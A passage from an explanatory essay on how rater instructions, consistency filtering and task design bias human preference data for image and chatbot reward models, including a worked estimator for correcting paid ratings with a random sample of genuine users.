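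The results on HPD v2 don't fit this pattern. Its workers were also paid and instructed, yet both models trained on users' choices predicted the workers' choices better than ImageReward did. Part of the reason may be the HPD v2 guideline, under which workers should put a more attractive and realistic image first, even if the other image matches the request better. In one of its examples, the request is for a cat with two horns, but a cat with elf ears ranks first because the other picture is blurred and malformed.

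Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore also tends to choose attractive images, sometimes over ones that follow the prompt better. A model that predicts an image's attractiveness scored 76.8% on HPD v2, ahead of ImageReward. But it did no better than the random baseline on Pick-a-Pic, so the users there weren't choosing on looks alone. The qualities raters are instructed to favour may matter as much as whether they have instructions.

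These datasets also differ in many ways besides the raters:

- HPS and ImageReward learned from images made by Stable Diffusion, while Pick-a-Pic used four generators, and HPD v2 used nine plus real photographs.
- Pick-a-Pic's users wrote their own prompts. ImageReward took its prompts from a public collection, and Wu's team had ChatGPT rewrite prompts from the same collection.
- PickScore learned from about 584,000 choices, ImageReward from 137,000 and HPS from 25,000.
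- The models differ in size, design and training settings.

The amount of data could help explain why PickScore does best with its own users. It is a poor explanation for HPS's lead over ImageReward with those users, because HPS had less data, although each of its choices was among about four images. That lead is 5.6 points on 500 pairs, so chance may account for some of it.

A cleaner test would have both groups label the same pairs, train identical models on equal numbers of labels, and test each model on both groups. Kern and colleagues did this with their five layouts, using BERT, a small language model. The models predicted labels from their own layout no better than labels from the others, even though the layouts had produced different shares of offensive tweets. If a layout mainly makes people quicker to call something offensive, a model trained on it may still rank the tweets in much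 the same order as the other models. A reward model that works well on another group therefore does not prove that the groups judge alike, and researchers should also compare the groups' choices directly.

### What consistency tests catch

A company can also check whether each rater's judgements are stable. Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating an item later, rewording it without changing its meaning, and swapping the order of the two answers. They also suggest checking whether a rater takes a coherent position on related items. They estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project, though each rater needs at least 15 to 20 repeats for a reliable score. Their main experiments use existing data and cover repetition over time and rewording, but not answer order.

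They sort responses into four kinds. A non-attitude is an answer from somebody who has no real preference. A constructed preference is one somebody forms on the spot from whatever stands out. A measurement artefact comes from a problem with the task, such as confusion about the scale. A genuine preference reflects what the person values, even if their view isn't fully settled.

The researchers applied this scheme to PRISM, a 2024 collection of chatbot ratings. They found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points.

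| Kind of response | Example | Scores from one person | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | An ordinary reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | A reply that only repeated the user's message | 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing that someone who leads an insurrection can't be good | 63 and 85 | 1 |

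The researchers sorted these cases by their own judgement, so other people might get different counts. They also selected the cases for being inconsistent, so the counts don't show how common each kind is among ratings in general.

To test the effect of wording, Ghafouri's team used the dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 Prolific participants scored the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system, from 0 (asking about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (asking how to traffic children). The team picked out three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, a participant's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One participant gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

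The researchers found that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. To identify these raters, they compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much the scores varied across random sets of requests. They treated people with relatively high variation within themes as inconsistent, and didn't use repeated or reworded items. But requests on one theme can differ greatly in harm, and Li and colleagues had deliberately included requests at many levels. A careful rater who separates mild requests from serious ones could therefore look inconsistent.

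The 18.6% also seems too high. For the detailed results, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the dividing line between harmless and harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. The published percentage appears to add the two together.

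Even 11% is a substantial change, though PluriHarms deliberately includes many borderline requests, which a small shift is enough to flip. The more consistent half gave scores about 13 points higher on average, so removing everyone else makes the labels stricter. The data don't show that the stricter labels are more accurate, and the researchers leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

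None of these tests would detect a rater who faithfully applies a biased guideline, because the guideline leads that rater to the same answer every time. A rater who tries to imagine what the user needs may choose differently the second time. Removing inconsistent raters could therefore increase the guideline's influence on the data.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a rater can misinterpret a criterion and still be consistent. They recommend interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria and comparing different groups of raters. But if every group has read the same guideline, the company also needs judgements from people who haven't read it.

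### Correcting paid ratings with a sample of users

Genuine users can supply those judgements, and a few hundred may be enough to correct thousands of paid ones. Suppose paid raters prefer a new model to the old one in 62% of 10,000 comparisons. The company picks 400 of these at random and also gets a judgement from the user who made each request. On those 400, the paid raters prefer the new model 60% of the time and the users 52%. The difference estimator applies the gap between the groups to the full set:

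62% + (52% − 60%) = 54%

The uncertainty depends on how often users and paid raters agree about individual comparisons. Where they agree, the difference between them is zero, so only the disagreements make the correction noisy. If they agree on 90% of comparisons, the standard error is approximately

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 10,000 + (0.10 − 0.08²) / 400) = 0.016, or 1.6 points

The first term of the sum is the chance error in the large paid sample, and the second is the error in the correction. In the second term, 0.10 is the rate of disagreement and 0.08 is the average gap between the groups. With the users' 400 judgements alone, the standard error would be √(0.52 × 0.48 / 400), or about 2.5 points. At 90% agreement, the company gets the precision of about 970 user judgements while collecting only 400.

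If the groups agree on only 75% of comparisons, the disagreement rate is 0.25 instead of 0.10, and the standard error rises to about 2.5 points. The estimate is then no more precise with the 10,000 paid ratings than with the 400 user judgements alone. At 63% agreement, the rate at which Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed in 2022, the standard error would be about 3 points, so the company would do better to ignore the paid ratings. Onlookers who judged on behalf of Pick-a-Pic and BlenderBot 3 users matched those users' own judgements only 68% to 79% of the time, under different scoring rules, so 90% agreement may be hard to reach.

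At 75% agreement, the company can still benefit from the paid ratings by giving them less weight. It starts with the users' 52% and adds only part of the 2-point difference between the paid raters' result on all 10,000 comparisons and their result on the sample. The best weight here is about one half, which gives an estimate of 53% with a standard error of about 2.2 points.

The correction depends on a random sample of users, because any bias in who responds carries over into the corrected estimate. The company also has to repeat the correction when it changes the guideline. The estimator corrects an average but leaves individual labels unchanged. An average gap of 8 points could come from a large gap on emails and none on coding questions, and a reward model trained on the original labels would still learn the wrong preferences for emails.

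### Changing the task

Task creators can also try to prevent instruction bias, although the evidence for most remedies is indirect. They can vary the examples so that the short answer wins in some and the long answer in others. Parmar and colleagues found that workers copied patterns even from long lists of examples, which suggests that adding more examples of the same kind won't help. Task creators could also randomly assign raters different sets of examples and check whether each rater's choices follow the examples they saw.

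The same method works for whole versions of the instructions. If a company had used only the one-screen layout in the experiment by Kern and colleagues, it would have reported that 51.6% of the tweets were offensive. The average across all five layouts was 56.5%. The average depends less on one arbitrary decision, though it isn't necessarily right, and the spread between layouts shows how much such decisions matter. Averaging doesn't remove the bias caused by a rule that every version contains.

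Using several versions matters for AI graders too. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label the same 3,000 tweets using 12 task designs, with three runs of each. The definitions stayed the same, but the designs varied the order of the questions, whether the model saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. Typical agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.91 between runs of one design but 0.76 between designs. Repeating only one design would therefore have made the labels look more dependable than they were.

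Random selection of tweets alone would give the estimated share of offensive tweets a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points. Including the effects of design and model choice raised the margin to 12.8 points. The models' results also varied more with the design than people's had with the layout, with a standard deviation of about 5.6 points compared with 2.7 to 3.3. But Reiter and colleagues changed more things for the models than Kern's team had for people, so the comparison may exaggerate how much more sensitive the models are.

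Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, but didn't test, asking separate questions about criteria such as accuracy, completeness and clarity instead of one about overall quality. In the experiment by Kern and colleagues, putting the two questions on separate screens raised the share of tweets labelled offensive in all four layouts. In an earlier experiment that they cite, splitting the questions lowered that share from 40.0% to about 34% or 35%. Separating questions can therefore change the answers in either direction, and neither experiment shows which answers are better. The task creator must still decide how much each criterion counts, which can bring back the bias of a fixed priority. Keeping an overall question as well lets raters record problems that the criteria leave out.

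Raters also need a way to avoid inventing a preference. Allowing ties worked well in Pick-a-Pic's pilot, and a reward model can learn from a tie by treating each option as equally likely to win. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend an "unsure" option and advise against penalising raters for using it. A company shouldn't combine the two, because a tie means that the rater sees no real difference, while "unsure" can mean that they don't know enough to judge. Hurried raters can also use either option to avoid making a judgement. If one rater uses them far more than others do on the same items, that rater may be making little effort, while heavy use by everyone suggests that the item or the criteria are unclear.

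Publishing the instructions lets other people repeat the task with different wording, though it doesn't make the ratings less biased. Because Wu and colleagues published their guideline, anyone using HPD v2 can see that its workers had to put a good-looking image ahead of one that matched the request. A developer who wants a model to follow requests closely therefore has a reason to collect other ratings.
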